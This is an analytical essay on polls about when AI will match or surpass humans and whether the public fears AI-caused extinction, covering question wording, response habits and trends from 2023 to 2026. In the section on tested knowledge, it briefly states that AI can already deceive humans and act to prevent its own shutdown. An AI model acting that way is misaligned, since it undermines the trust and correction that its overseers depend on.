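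If people who answered "never" or "not sure" are ranked last, the median is just over two years for expert-level AI and just over five for superhuman AI. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, which defined neither term, the median was five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. The 2025 survey's definitions probably helped people tell the two apart, although the samples and years also differ. The three-year difference between the 2025 medians doesn't show how long a typical person expected the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take, because the people in the middle of one ranking may not be in the middle of the other.

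The survey also asked directly how likely expert-level AI was to lead quickly to superhuman AI. Few people thought it would, according to Bryson Gillette, even though the briefing had just told them that many AI researchers thought the step could take months or even weeks. If the briefing had any effect, it should have made people more likely to expect a fast step, so the survey is unlikely to have caused their doubt.

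"Few" may be an exaggeration. Two sets of figures, broken down by how much respondents knew about AI, accompany this question and another about harm. One set averages 52% across the sample, which matches the half of adults who thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm without proper safeguards, so the other, which averages 32%, probably refers to the fast step. If so, about a third of adults thought a fast step very likely, including 42% of those who knew most about AI and 20% of those who knew least.

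If people doubt that superhuman AI will quickly follow human-level AI, their extinction estimates could depend less on when they expect human-level AI. Suppose someone thinks only superhuman AI could cause extinction. If they expect it within months of human-level AI, their date for human-level AI nearly determines when they think the danger begins. If they think it could take anywhere from two to forty years more, that date is much less useful for predicting their estimate of the risk by 2050.

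### Tested knowledge of AI

To measure knowledge, Bryson Gillette asked people whether AI could already do various things, would be able to within some number of years, or never would. It scored the answers and divided people into three groups: high (12 to 16 correct), moderate (8 to 11) and low (0 to 7). The high group was 24% of the sample, the moderate group 61% and the low group 15%. These are the percentages in each group who gave each answer about superhuman AI:

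| Answer about superhuman AI | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone will develop it | 77 | 66 | 54 |
| Something will prevent it | 15 | 24 | 31 |
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 79 | 65 | 48 |
| Losing control is a good reason not to develop it | 77 | 66 | 52 |
| Creating abundance is a good reason to develop it | 71 | 67 | 54 |

People who scored higher were more likely both to expect superhuman AI and to treat extinction as a reason against building it. The 31-point gap on extinction was the largest for any risk or benefit in the survey. But these answers don't measure how likely respondents thought extinction was, since someone who puts the chance at 2% could still call it a very good reason not to build superhuman AI.

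These are also differences between groups. Even in the high group, people who expected superhuman AI could have been less concerned about extinction than those who didn't. In that group, 77% expected superhuman AI and 79% called extinction a good reason not to develop it, so at least 56% must have given both answers. If exactly 56% did, extinction was a good reason for 73% of those who expected superhuman AI and for 100% of those who didn't. If the two answers were unrelated within each of the three groups, the differences between groups would produce a phi coefficient of only 0.03 for the whole sample.

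Age and education can't explain much of the 23-point gap between high and low scorers in expecting superhuman AI. High scorers were older and better educated, but 70% of people aged 55 and over expected superhuman AI, compared with 64% of younger adults, and graduates and non-graduates differed by only five points. Uncertainty doesn't explain much either, since leaving out people who answered "not sure" only reduces the gap to 20 points.

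Knowledge of AI could produce both differences. People who follow AI closely may have noticed how fast it is improving and may also have read researchers' warnings. They would then give higher answers to both questions, even if none of them inferred the danger from expecting superhuman AI to arrive.

The test may also measure suspicion of AI as well as knowledge. Respondents got credit for saying that AI can already deceive humans and can already act to prevent people from shutting it down. There is good evidence for both, but someone who is simply suspicious of AI would give the same answers without knowing the evidence. Fewer than half of respondents were right about deception, and fewer still about shutdown. Two extra points would move someone with a score of 10 or 11 from the moderate group to the high group, so the high group probably contains more people who already saw AI as dangerous.

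The link could also come from how carefully people answered. People who rush through a survey get more of the knowledge questions wrong and absorb less of the briefing. Those who read it properly learn that companies intend to build superhuman AI and that critics warn of extreme risks. Both facts could influence their later answers, creating a link that didn't exist before the survey. Omitting the briefing for a random half of the sample would have shown how much it contributed.

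The scale for risks was especially easy for careless readers to misread. It ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", and 23% of respondents put extinction on the "bad" side. Some of them may have thought extinction a poor argument against superhuman AI, but others may have meant that extinction would be bad. Between 20% and 25% put each of the 12 risks, which ranged from mass unemployment to extinction, on the "bad" side. Such similar figures could come from a group that dismissed every risk or one that misread the scale.

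Misreading would also help explain why high and low scorers differed more about risks than benefits. For superhuman AI, the gap averaged 25 points across six risks and 8 across six benefits. If low scorers had just been less willing to give strong opinions, the two gaps should have been about the same. A confusing risk scale would widen only the risk gap, but so would a real difference in how dangerous the two groups think AI is.

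### Self-rated experts

People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI gave very different answers from those who scored well on the test. Of these self-rated experts, 36% thought something would prevent the development of superhuman AI, compared with 15% of high scorers and 17% of people who claimed a basic understanding.

| Self-rated knowledge | Someone will develop superhuman AI | Something will prevent it |
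|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 20% |
| Basic | 70% | 17% |
| Working | 70% | 24% |
| Advanced or expert | 59% | 36% |

In this table, self-rated experts were about as likely to expect superhuman AI as people who claimed no knowledge. The latter were often unsure, while the experts mostly had an opinion and were more likely to think that technical obstacles or governments would get in the way.

People's ratings of their own AI knowledge bore little relation to their test scores. Of the high scorers, 45% said they had only a basic understanding of AI and 35% a working knowledge, so at most 20% could have claimed to be advanced or expert, compared with at most 28% of low scorers. High scorers used AI about as much as other adults.

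Youth explains part of the self-rated experts' scepticism, since young men in particular tended to rate their knowledge highly. But 28% of all adults under 55 thought something would prevent superhuman AI, so age alone doesn't explain the 36% among self-rated experts. Some of them may know of real obstacles, such as planned laws or electricity shortages. Others may have claimed expertise they didn't have, perhaps hoping to qualify for more paid surveys.

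People who said they worked in AI showed signs of agreeing indiscriminately. Bryson Gillette found that 52% of them supported unrestricted development. Slow, heavily regulated development had the most support among them, so at least 52% must have supported it and some must have supported both. Among self-rated experts, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of low scorers.

The published results don't show how self-rated experts judged extinction as a reason against superhuman AI. People who have worked in technology seem about as worried about extinction as Americans overall. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. Gallup found that views of AI as a threat differed little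 by sex or age but considerably by exposure to AI. Exposure, employment, test scores and confidence may each relate differently to extinction estimates, so none is a safe substitute for another.

Attention checks would help to separate knowledgeable people from careful ones. Bryson Gillette mentions none in its description of the survey. In a later poll of 1,004 likely voters, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), the pollster did weight people by whether they had passed attention checks. The weighting greatly reduced precision, giving a margin of error of 4.7 points, the same as an unweighted random sample of about 435 people. To measure a within-person link, it would be simpler to calculate the correlation separately for people who passed and people who failed. If it were much weaker among those who passed, careless answering would probably explain much of the link in the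 full sample.

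## Expectations and worry over time, 2023 to 2026

When nobody has published a crosstab of expectations about AI and worry about extinction, repeated polls can still show whether the two rise and fall together. If people fear extinction because they expect AI to surpass them, worry should tend to rise as that expectation spreads. In YouGov's American polls, the two moved in opposite directions between March 2025 and April 2026. The share who thought AI was, or was likely to become, more intelligent than people fell from 60% to 54%, while the share concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 45%.

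Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs* notes that most surveys capture attitudes at only one point in time, and that two recurring YouGov surveys are among the few sources on how attitudes to AI have changed.

### Concern about the end of the human race

In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* gives the result for late 2024. Later figures come from YouGov (2025) in March 2025, YouGov (2025) in June 2025 and YouGov (2026) in spring 2026.

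| Dates | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Worry fell by ten points and then recovered almost completely, so comparing only 2023 with 2026 would miss both changes. The smaller polls have margins of error of about four points, so the differences between 36% and 37%, and between 43% and 45%, could be due to chance. The fall and the recovery are both too large for that.

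The age pattern changed even more. In YouGov's smaller poll of April 2023, adults under 30 were twice as likely as the over-65s to be concerned (60% against 30%). In March 2025 they were less likely (27% against 35%), and by April 2026 the groups were about level (43% and 44%). Sampling error can't explain the fall from 60% to 27%, even though only two or three hundred people under 30 answered each time. In 2023, younger people both expected human-level AI sooner and worried more, which suggested a link between the two. Two years later the results no longer suggested one, although 60% of under-30s and 56% of over-65s still thought AI was or would become more intelligent than people.

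YouGov kept the wording of the extinction question but changed the questions around it. In March 2025, it was the last of ten published questions on AI and came after a list of 15 possible harms and a question about job losses. In April 2026, it was the last of 30. If the 2026 respondents answered in the published order, they had just been asked about conscious AI, AI that encourages people to harm themselves, and AI that decides when to use deadly force. Those questions may have raised the 2026 figure by a few points.

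### Expectations fell while worry rose

The March 2025 and April 2026 surveys are especially useful because both also asked how likely AI was to "eventually become more intelligent than people". These are the percentages:

| Answer | March 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It already is | 13 | 10 |
| Very likely | 25 | 20 |
| Somewhat likely | 22 | 24 |
| Not very likely | 15 | 13 |
| Not likely at all | 9 | 14 |
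| Not sure | 17 | 19 |

The share who said AI was already more intelligent than people or very likely to become so fell from 38% to 30%, and the share who thought it not likely at all rose from 9% to 14%. More people were unsure on both questions in 2026, but even among those with an opinion, the share with this expectation fell from 71% to 67% and the share who were worried rose from 43% to 54%.

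The change in each total has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, after accounting for weighting. The eight-point rise in worry is unlikely to be due to chance, but the six-point fall in expectations barely exceeds the margin. It is safer to conclude only that expectations did not rise along with worry.

Question order could have affected this comparison too. In March 2025, the question about intelligence followed a few general questions about using, trusting and regulating AI. In April 2026, respondents had first compared AI with human professionals at 15 tasks in the present, and then at 15 tasks a decade later. Most people expected AI to match or beat the professionals at only 5 of the 22 tasks on the second list. Someone who has just said that AI will still be worse than people at therapy, comedy and judging court cases may well hesitate to call it more intelligent. The question order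 could therefore have lowered expectations and raised worry without any change in what Americans believed.

The task questions also show that Americans expected little progress. Averaged over the 22 tasks, 37% of respondents thought AI was already at least as good as professionals, and 41% thought it would be in ten years. The share rose most for driving, from 30% to 42%, and fell for translation, from 67% to 64%. Some people probably got bored and repeated their first set of answers, which would make the expected progress look smaller than it was. Even so, these figures give little sign that the public had become worried because it expected AI to improve quickly.

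Worry about extinction followed general opinion of AI more closely. The share of Americans who thought AI's effects on society would be negative was 34% in December 2024, 40% in March 2025, 47% in June 2025 and 46% in April 2026. The share worried about extinction in the same surveys was 36%, 37%, 43% and 45%. People may have become more worried about extinction because they had come to dislike AI in general, or the same news stories may have influenced both answers.

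None of this rules out a link between expectations and worry, because even a fairly strong link would have had little effect on the totals. If people who expect superhuman AI were 30 points more likely to worry than everyone else, a six-point fall in expectations would lower worry by only about two points (0.3 × 6), which other influences could easily outweigh. Expectations would have to rise by about 27 points to raise worry by eight.

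The question about intelligence has no date, so Americans who expected superhuman AI could also have come to expect it decades sooner, even though the share who expected it at all fell.

### Other repeated questions about arrival

In March 2023, Public First asked Americans when AI would be as smart as a human, and 56% said it already was or would be by the end of the 2030s. A year later, 55% said so. In YouGov's polls, the share who were worried fell from 46% to 43% during 2023 and to 36% by the end of 2024. Worry therefore seems to have declined while expected dates stayed about the same.

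The two polls give some evidence, though thin, about how people choose dates. Some people might always think of human-level AI as about 16 years away. They would have said 2039 in the first poll and 2040 in the second, and so left the group expecting it by the end of the 2030s. That group barely shrank, so either few people think this way or others moved their dates earlier.

The longest series is YouGov's tracker on robots, which surveys between 1,001 and 1,085 American adults twice a year, according to YouGov's *Robot intelligence*. The data Our World in Data compiled begin in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, so the tracker covers both the fall and the recovery in worry.

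However, as AI improves, people may move from saying that robots will become more intelligent than humans to saying that most already are. The share giving the first answer would then fall even though people had become more impressed, so researchers should add the two shares together. The word "robots" may also make people think of machines with bodies, which have improved much less visibly than chatbots. Each wave includes only about a thousand people, so a change of two or three percentage points between waves means little.

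### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026, staff at AI companies publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction within ten years. Anyone who believes this, and thinks only human-level AI could end humanity, must also think human-level AI could arrive by then. Several pollsters surveyed the public that month, but their headline results covered danger, regulation and the pace of development, and none gave a date for human-level AI. A crosstab of arrival and extinction estimates from any of these polls would have been unusually informative.

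In a Public First poll for Politico, about two-thirds of Americans surveyed saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published on 16 September. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt* (2026) gives a figure of 63%, presumably for the same result.

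This figure isn't directly comparable with the 22% who told Rethink Priorities in 2023 that extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. The threefold difference doesn't show that fear tripled, because people can see a moderate risk in something they think is unlikely. Most people would call a 5% chance of dying in an operation at least a moderate risk, but few would say that death was moderately likely.

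Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presents the Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believe the warnings from AI leaders. Without an earlier result for the same question, the poll can't show whether the warnings persuaded anyone. "Terrified" is also much stronger than seeing a moderate risk. When YouGov asked Americans in April 2026 to pick words for how they felt about advances in AI, 23% picked "scared" and 54% "cautious", compared with 22% and 54% in March 2025. The share who picked "scared" had barely changed, although the share concerned about the end of the human race had risen by eight points.

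In the Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The total of 73% is 28 points above YouGov's figure for April. Part of the gap arises because 18% of YouGov's sample had no opinion, compared with about 2% of Quinnipiac's. Among people with an opinion, the figures were 54% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac, a gap of 20 points.

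The September warnings may explain some of that gap, but the wording probably explains more. Saying that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival is a much weaker claim than saying it "will cause the end of the human race". The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for stricter control of AI, used similar wording in August 2023, and 76% said that AI could eventually threaten human existence. YouGov's figures that year were 46% and 43%. Two very different sponsors, three years apart, found that about three-quarters of Americans accept that AI could threaten humanity. This suggests that the high figure in 2023 owed more to the words "could" and "threaten" than to any other bias of the sponsor's, and that the high figure in 2026 is poor evidence of a sudden change. Both the institute's question and Quinnipiac's are about danger, not about when human-level AI will arrive.

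Quinnipiac also asked a broader question before the warnings. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from its poll in March. A person can become more worried about extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in everyday life.

Earlier that year, Jain and another commentator, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, had discussed the poll in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. They argued that the danger would stay theoretical for voters until they saw effects in their own lives, and Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would change this. Quinnipiac's steady figure fits that view, since a warning about the next ten years doesn't change anything people notice in their daily lives.

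Most Americans seem to want AI companies to slow down but not stop. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted development to slow and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) also reports that people prefer slowing development to stopping it, and that they are optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about jobs. Like support for a pause in 2023, these answers don't show when people expect human-level AI to arrive.

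On 10 September, YouGov also asked people in Britain about extinction, using yet another wording. *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked whether this was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who puts the chance at 3% and someone who puts it at 90% might both call it realistic. The question is a reasonable way to find out how many people dismiss the idea entirely, but it can't extend the American series. After that week's warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry was growing in Britain too.

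### The political gap

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives in the United States were worried about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

The conservative figure looks more stable than it probably was. YouGov's surveys of March 2025 and April 2026 give results by party, and Republicans' worry changed a great deal in between. These are the percentages:

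| | Concerned, March 2025 | Concerned, April 2026 | Expected AI to surpass people, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 38 | 52 | 62 |
| Independents | 38 | 38 | 58 |
| Republicans | 35 | 48 | 60 |

Worry rose by 14 points among Democrats, 13 among Republicans and not at all among independents. Each change has a margin of error of nine or ten points, so the difference between the two parties and the independents may be partly chance. But the rise among Republicans was probably real. If conservatives followed the same course, their worry fell after 2023 and then recovered.

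The four-point gap between the parties in April 2026 is much smaller than the 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives that September. Most of the gap may have opened over the summer, or liberals may already have been more worried than other Democrats in April, so that party figures understated the divide. By 18–21 September, the parties were far apart on AI risks in general. In a poll for *The Economist*, described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious.

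Polls from 2025 show little sign of the later partisan gap, and some show the reverse. Using data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Its full statistical model, which included other demographic traits, explained only 8% of the variation in concern. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll that month, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think AI would destroy humanity. In August, YouGov (2025) asked people for the three most likely causes of human extinction, and 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats included AI. As in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, climate change probably explains part of that gap, since 56% of Democrats chose it, compared with only 12% of Republicans.

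In YouGov's March 2025 survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about all 15 other harms listed, from political propaganda (70% against 43%) to growing dependence on technology (49% against 47%). But only 12% of Democrats were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 14% of Republicans. One plausible explanation of the later gap on extinction is that many liberals already disliked AI for other reasons but had thought of extinction as science fiction, and added it to their concerns once they began to take it seriously.

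A general dislike of AI doesn't explain the rise among Republicans, though. The share of Republicans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose only from 39% to 41% between March 2025 and April 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 41% to 51%.

Expectations about AI's intelligence did not divide the parties in this way, at least up to autumn 2025. In March 2025, Democrats and Republicans were two points apart on whether AI was or would become more intelligent than people, and Trump voters were somewhat more likely than Harris voters to think so (66% against 60%). In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, equal shares of both parties thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

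Expectations could have diverged since then, but the 17-point gap in worry is too large for a modest divergence to explain. If we again assume that people who expect superhuman AI are 30 points more likely to worry, whatever their politics, liberals would have to be 57 points more likely than conservatives to expect it for expectations alone to produce the gap. Distrust of the companies is a more plausible explanation. In April 2026, 54% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were very concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies.

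The March 2025 survey has a simpler example of the same thing. In it, 66% of men and 55% of women thought AI was or would become more intelligent than people, but almost equal shares were worried about extinction (36% of men and 37% of women).

### Why matching trends would not prove a link

Even if expectations and worry had risen together, that would not have shown that one caused the other, because different people could have changed their minds about each question. Suppose that out of 100 people, ten read about a new model and decide that superhuman AI is coming, while ten others see a film and start to worry about extinction. Each total rises by ten points, though nobody has connected the two ideas.

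Opposite trends are no better as evidence *against* a link. The table shows two invented ways in which 100 people could have produced YouGov's totals, 60 expecting superhuman AI and 37 worried in 2025, then 54 and 45 in 2026:

| | Expect it and worry | Expect it only | Worry only | Neither | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive link, 2025 | 30 | 30 | 7 | 33 | 0.33 |
| Positive link, 2026 | 34 | 20 | 11 | 35 | 0.39 |
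| Negative link, 2025 | 15 | 45 | 22 | 18 | −0.30 |
| Negative link, 2026 | 17 | 37 | 28 | 18 | −0.29 |

In the first pair of rows, people who expect superhuman AI are much more likely than others to worry in both years, and the link becomes slightly stronger as the gap between the totals grows. In the second pair, they are much less likely than others to worry. The real correlation (phi) could have been anywhere from −0.94 to +0.63 in 2025 and from −0.98 to +0.83 in 2026.

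The underlying problem is that a change in two totals gives one equation with two unknowns:

change in worry = b × change in expectations + change from everything else

Here b is the amount by which a person's worry rises if they come to expect superhuman AI. With YouGov's figures, 8 = −6b + everything else. Everything else therefore raised worry by about 10 points if b is 0.3, 8 points if b is zero, and about 6 points if b is −0.3. More surveys would help estimate b only if the other influences stayed constant or changed independently of expectations, which is unlikely because a single news story can affect both.

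Interviewing the same people twice would largely solve this. A researcher could then compare those who had become more convinced that superhuman AI was coming with those who had become less convinced. News that made everyone more worried would affect both groups and cancel out. Stable traits, such as a gloomy temperament or a habit of choosing the first option, would also cancel out, because they would affect a person's answers the same way both times. YouGov draws its samples from one panel, so some members have presumably answered both questions more than once, and the company could match their answers.

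Even this would leave some doubt about cause and effect. Someone who believed the warnings of September 2026 might have brought forward their date for human-level AI and raised their estimate of extinction at the same time, because the warnings contained both claims. Neither change would have caused the other. Careless answers would also be a problem, since a respondent who picks at random each time appears to have changed their mind. That noise would weaken any correlation between the changes, but with 1,000 people interviewed twice, a researcher could still detect one as small as about 0.06.

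## How question wording and answering habits affect the link

Even a crosstab of arrival estimates against extinction estimates could mislead, because part of the pattern could come from the questionnaire. People who agree with every statement can make unrelated opinions look linked, and people who guess can make a real link look weaker. Few pollsters have tested for these effects in questions about AI, so some of the evidence comes from surveys on other subjects.

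### Agreeing with everything

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they agree with two statements, "AI will soon match humans" and "AI is likely to cause human extinction". Of these people, 100 agree with any statement they are given. Half of the other 900 agree with each statement, and their opinions on the two are unrelated. Phi for the whole sample is then 0.09, although nobody has connected the two ideas. The effect is larger when fewer people really agree. If only 20% of the 900 agree with each statement, the same 100 people raise phi to 0.29.

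Reversing one of the statements reveals the habit. If the first becomes "AI will never match humans", the 100 agree with that too, and phi in the half-and-half example is again 0.09. People who *doubt* human-level AI now seem slightly more inclined to expect extinction. If the link were real, people who agreed with the reversed statement would tend to disagree with the one about extinction. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* states the general rule that the habit makes positive correlations more positive and negative ones less negative.

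The October 2025 poll for Yahoo asked respondents to rate how likely AI was to do any intellectual task a human can, and how likely it was never to surpass human intelligence. If both ratings were positively correlated with the rating for "destroy humanity", a habit of calling things likely would be the first explanation to consider.

YouGov's second poll of April 2023 gives a rough idea of how much such habits could matter. One in ten respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine of the listed causes of extinction, including alien invasion, and 17% were not concerned about any. Those two groups alone would make concern about AI (46%) and concern about aliens (25%) correlate at about 0.27, even if everyone else's answers to the two questions were unrelated. Some people may really fear everything on the list, but this correlation would not show that the public connects AI with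 aliens. A similar correlation between answers about early AI and extinction would be equally suspect if both questions used the same scale.

Comparing answers across the list also helps show whether group differences are specific to AI. Frequent users of AI tools were far more concerned about AI than people who never used them, but the two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%). A habit of answering "concerned" therefore can't explain the whole gap, though non-users were less concerned about some other causes too. The age gap looks less specific to AI because it was about as large for asteroid impact and alien invasion. Much of young people's greater concern in 2023 may therefore have had nothing to do with AI, let alone with when human-level AI would arrive.

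### Liking and disliking AI

Someone who dislikes AI may expect harm from it without having any view on when it will match humans. Dislike then adds variation to extinction estimates that is unrelated to arrival estimates, and this dilutes the link. The size of the effect follows from

r(A,E) = r(D,A) × r(D,E) + p × √((1 − r(D,A)²) × (1 − r(D,E)²))

where A is early arrival, E is extinction, D is dislike, and p is the correlation between A and E among people who dislike AI equally. Suppose p is 0.4 and dislike has a correlation of 0.6 with extinction estimates but none with arrival estimates. The correlation in the whole sample is then 0.32.

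The whole-sample figure falls much further if people who like AI also expect it sooner, as enthusiasts may. With a correlation of −0.3 between disliking AI and expecting it early, the figure is only 0.13, and a researcher who ignored attitudes would conclude that people barely connect the two judgments. But some people may dislike AI *because* they expect it soon and think it could kill everyone, and controlling for attitudes would then remove part of the link the researcher wanted to measure.

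Answers about extinction do seem to reflect something besides general dislike of AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines on one of three subjects, which were AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms and its benefits, while a control group read none. A factor analysis, which looks for sets of answers that vary together, separated answers about existential risks from those about immediate ones.

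But the two were not completely independent. In the first study, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale, and ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18. In the third study, the increases were 0.25 and 0.12, and the smaller increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

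### Naming a cause

In YouGov's second April 2023 poll, more people were concerned about AI ending humanity (46%) than about humanity ending at all (43%). That three-point gap could be chance, but the equivalent gap for nuclear weapons was 23 points, which is too large to be chance. YouGov skipped the follow-up question for people who thought a cause impossible (10% for AI), which should have lowered the figures for named causes. But YouGov always asked the general question first, so concern about named causes may have been higher partly because people had by then spent several minutes thinking about the end of the world.

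A British survey suggests that prompting particularly affects how often people name AI as an extinction risk. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9% mentioned AI, compared with about 17% who picked it from a list in a 2023 YouGov poll. For climate change, the figures were 58% unprompted and 38% from the list. AI was named less often in the open question even though most people in the Rethink Priorities survey gave three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem mostly to have picked two. Perhaps people find extinction by AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, or they think of it unprompted but worry about looking silly.

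If naming AI raises everyone's concern equally, the correlation between concern and arrival estimates stays about the same. But the link should weaken if naming AI mostly affects people who had never thought about the subject, because their arrival estimates are probably guesses too. Limiting people to three causes also distorts the results because, as Rethink Priorities points out, it makes the choices negatively correlated with one another by default.

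Asking about arrival first could also affect answers about extinction. YouGov's larger poll earlier that month asked how likely AI was to surpass human intelligence, and whether people supported a pause in AI development, before asking about extinction. In the second poll, YouGov dropped the question about surpassing human intelligence and moved the pause question after those on extinction. In both polls, 46% were concerned about extinction.

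This is reassuring about the overall level of concern, but not about the correlation. An opening question on superhuman AI might raise concern among people who expect it and lower concern among people who doubt it, which would create a link without changing the total. YouGov also added questions about other causes of extinction, which could have offset the effect of the ones it removed. A pollster could test for an order effect by asking a random half of one sample about arrival first and the other half about extinction first, then comparing the two correlations.

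### Guesses and careless answers

Random error weakens a correlation by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people rather than guesswork on the day. A researcher can estimate it by asking the same people the same question twice. If the true correlation between early arrival and extinction estimates is 0.5, and each answer has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.25. A survey of 1,000 people could easily detect that, but a reader would mistake a fairly strong link for a weak one. With a true correlation of 0.2 and reliabilities of 0.3, the observed correlation would be 0.06, which is barely distinguishable from chance in a sample of that size.

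The formula also limits how high an observed correlation can be. Two answers with reliabilities of 0.5 can't correlate above 0.5 unless their errors are related. The Swedish correlation of 0.70 between dates therefore means either that those answers were fairly reliable or that a shared habit, such as answering "soon", affected both. Reliability can also differ between groups. If it is 0.8 for specialists' answers and 0.5 for the public's, a true correlation of 0.5 in both groups will appear as 0.40 among specialists and 0.25 among the public.

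*Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* distinguishes careless respondents who pick options at random, which weakens correlations, from those who give the same answer every time, which inflates them. In *More than just noise*, Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026) included an instruction to choose "Neutral" in a questionnaire on sustainable development, and 11% of 1,112 Turkish students missed it. Excluding those students modestly strengthened the correlations with related attitudes.

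In that survey, all six reverse-worded questions were among the ten that careless answering distorted most. Reverse-worded questions are therefore an imperfect way to correct for the habit of agreeing, because a hurried reader who misses the word "never" will give the opposite of their real opinion.

Nobody appears to have published the reliability of the public's arrival or extinction estimates. The closest evidence is a small set of polls by AI Impacts, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, then read an argument about AI risk and estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 65% repeated their first answer, 20% went up and 15% went down. These figures can't be used to calculate reliability, because people may have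 remembered their first answer and the argument may have changed some minds.

One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Respondents found it the third most compelling argument that AI threatened humanity. Some may have been judging whether the claim about music was true, which was not the question AI Impacts meant to ask.

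### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of an answer format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies forecasting. It asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, it asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them ten examples. These ran from a coin landing on tails (1 in 2) through a lifetime risk of death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians were:

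| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

Since 2% is 1 in 50, the median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. People may see percentages as running from 1 to 99 and choose a low one to mean "very unlikely", while a list that includes lightning deaths makes tiny probabilities seem normal. It isn't clear which median better reflects what people believe. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who works at the institute, says researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such improbable events.

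Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, uses the 2% figure as evidence that the public and experts agree about AI. That conclusion depends on the answer format, because the comparison would look very different if the public had answered in odds and the experts had not.

Smaller changes, such as to the answer format, also affect results. In the AI Impacts polls, people gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider. AI Impacts thinks the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Garry, Ford and Johns (2020), in *Coronavirus conspiracy beliefs, mistrust, and compliance*, randomly gave 2,057 English adults different answer options for the same statements. Support for conspiracy theories among those offered three degrees of agreement,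 three of disagreement and a "don't know" was 62% as high as among those offered four degrees of agreement and one option to disagree.

A question format can change the totals without changing the link. If the odds format had divided everyone's extinction estimate by 600,000, respondents would stay in the same order, and any Spearman correlation with arrival estimates would be the same. If some people had stayed near 1 in 50 while others dropped to one in a billion, the order could be very different, and so could the correlation. The Forecasting Research Institute could check this by correlating each person's two answers. The balanced options used by Garry and colleagues had a large effect on the totals. The researchers also expected these options to show a stronger correlation between conspiracy beliefs and breaking the rules on social distancing and masks, but the results were mixed.

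Percentages make correlations harder to measure because they give many sceptics the same score. In *Public opinion about existential risk*, 134 of 395 people put the chance of human extinction within 50 years at 0%. One of them might have thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a billion, but they would be tied in a ranking. If the people in this group who expected human-level AI sooner also thought extinction was more likely, the percentages wouldn't show it.

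### Likelihood and priority

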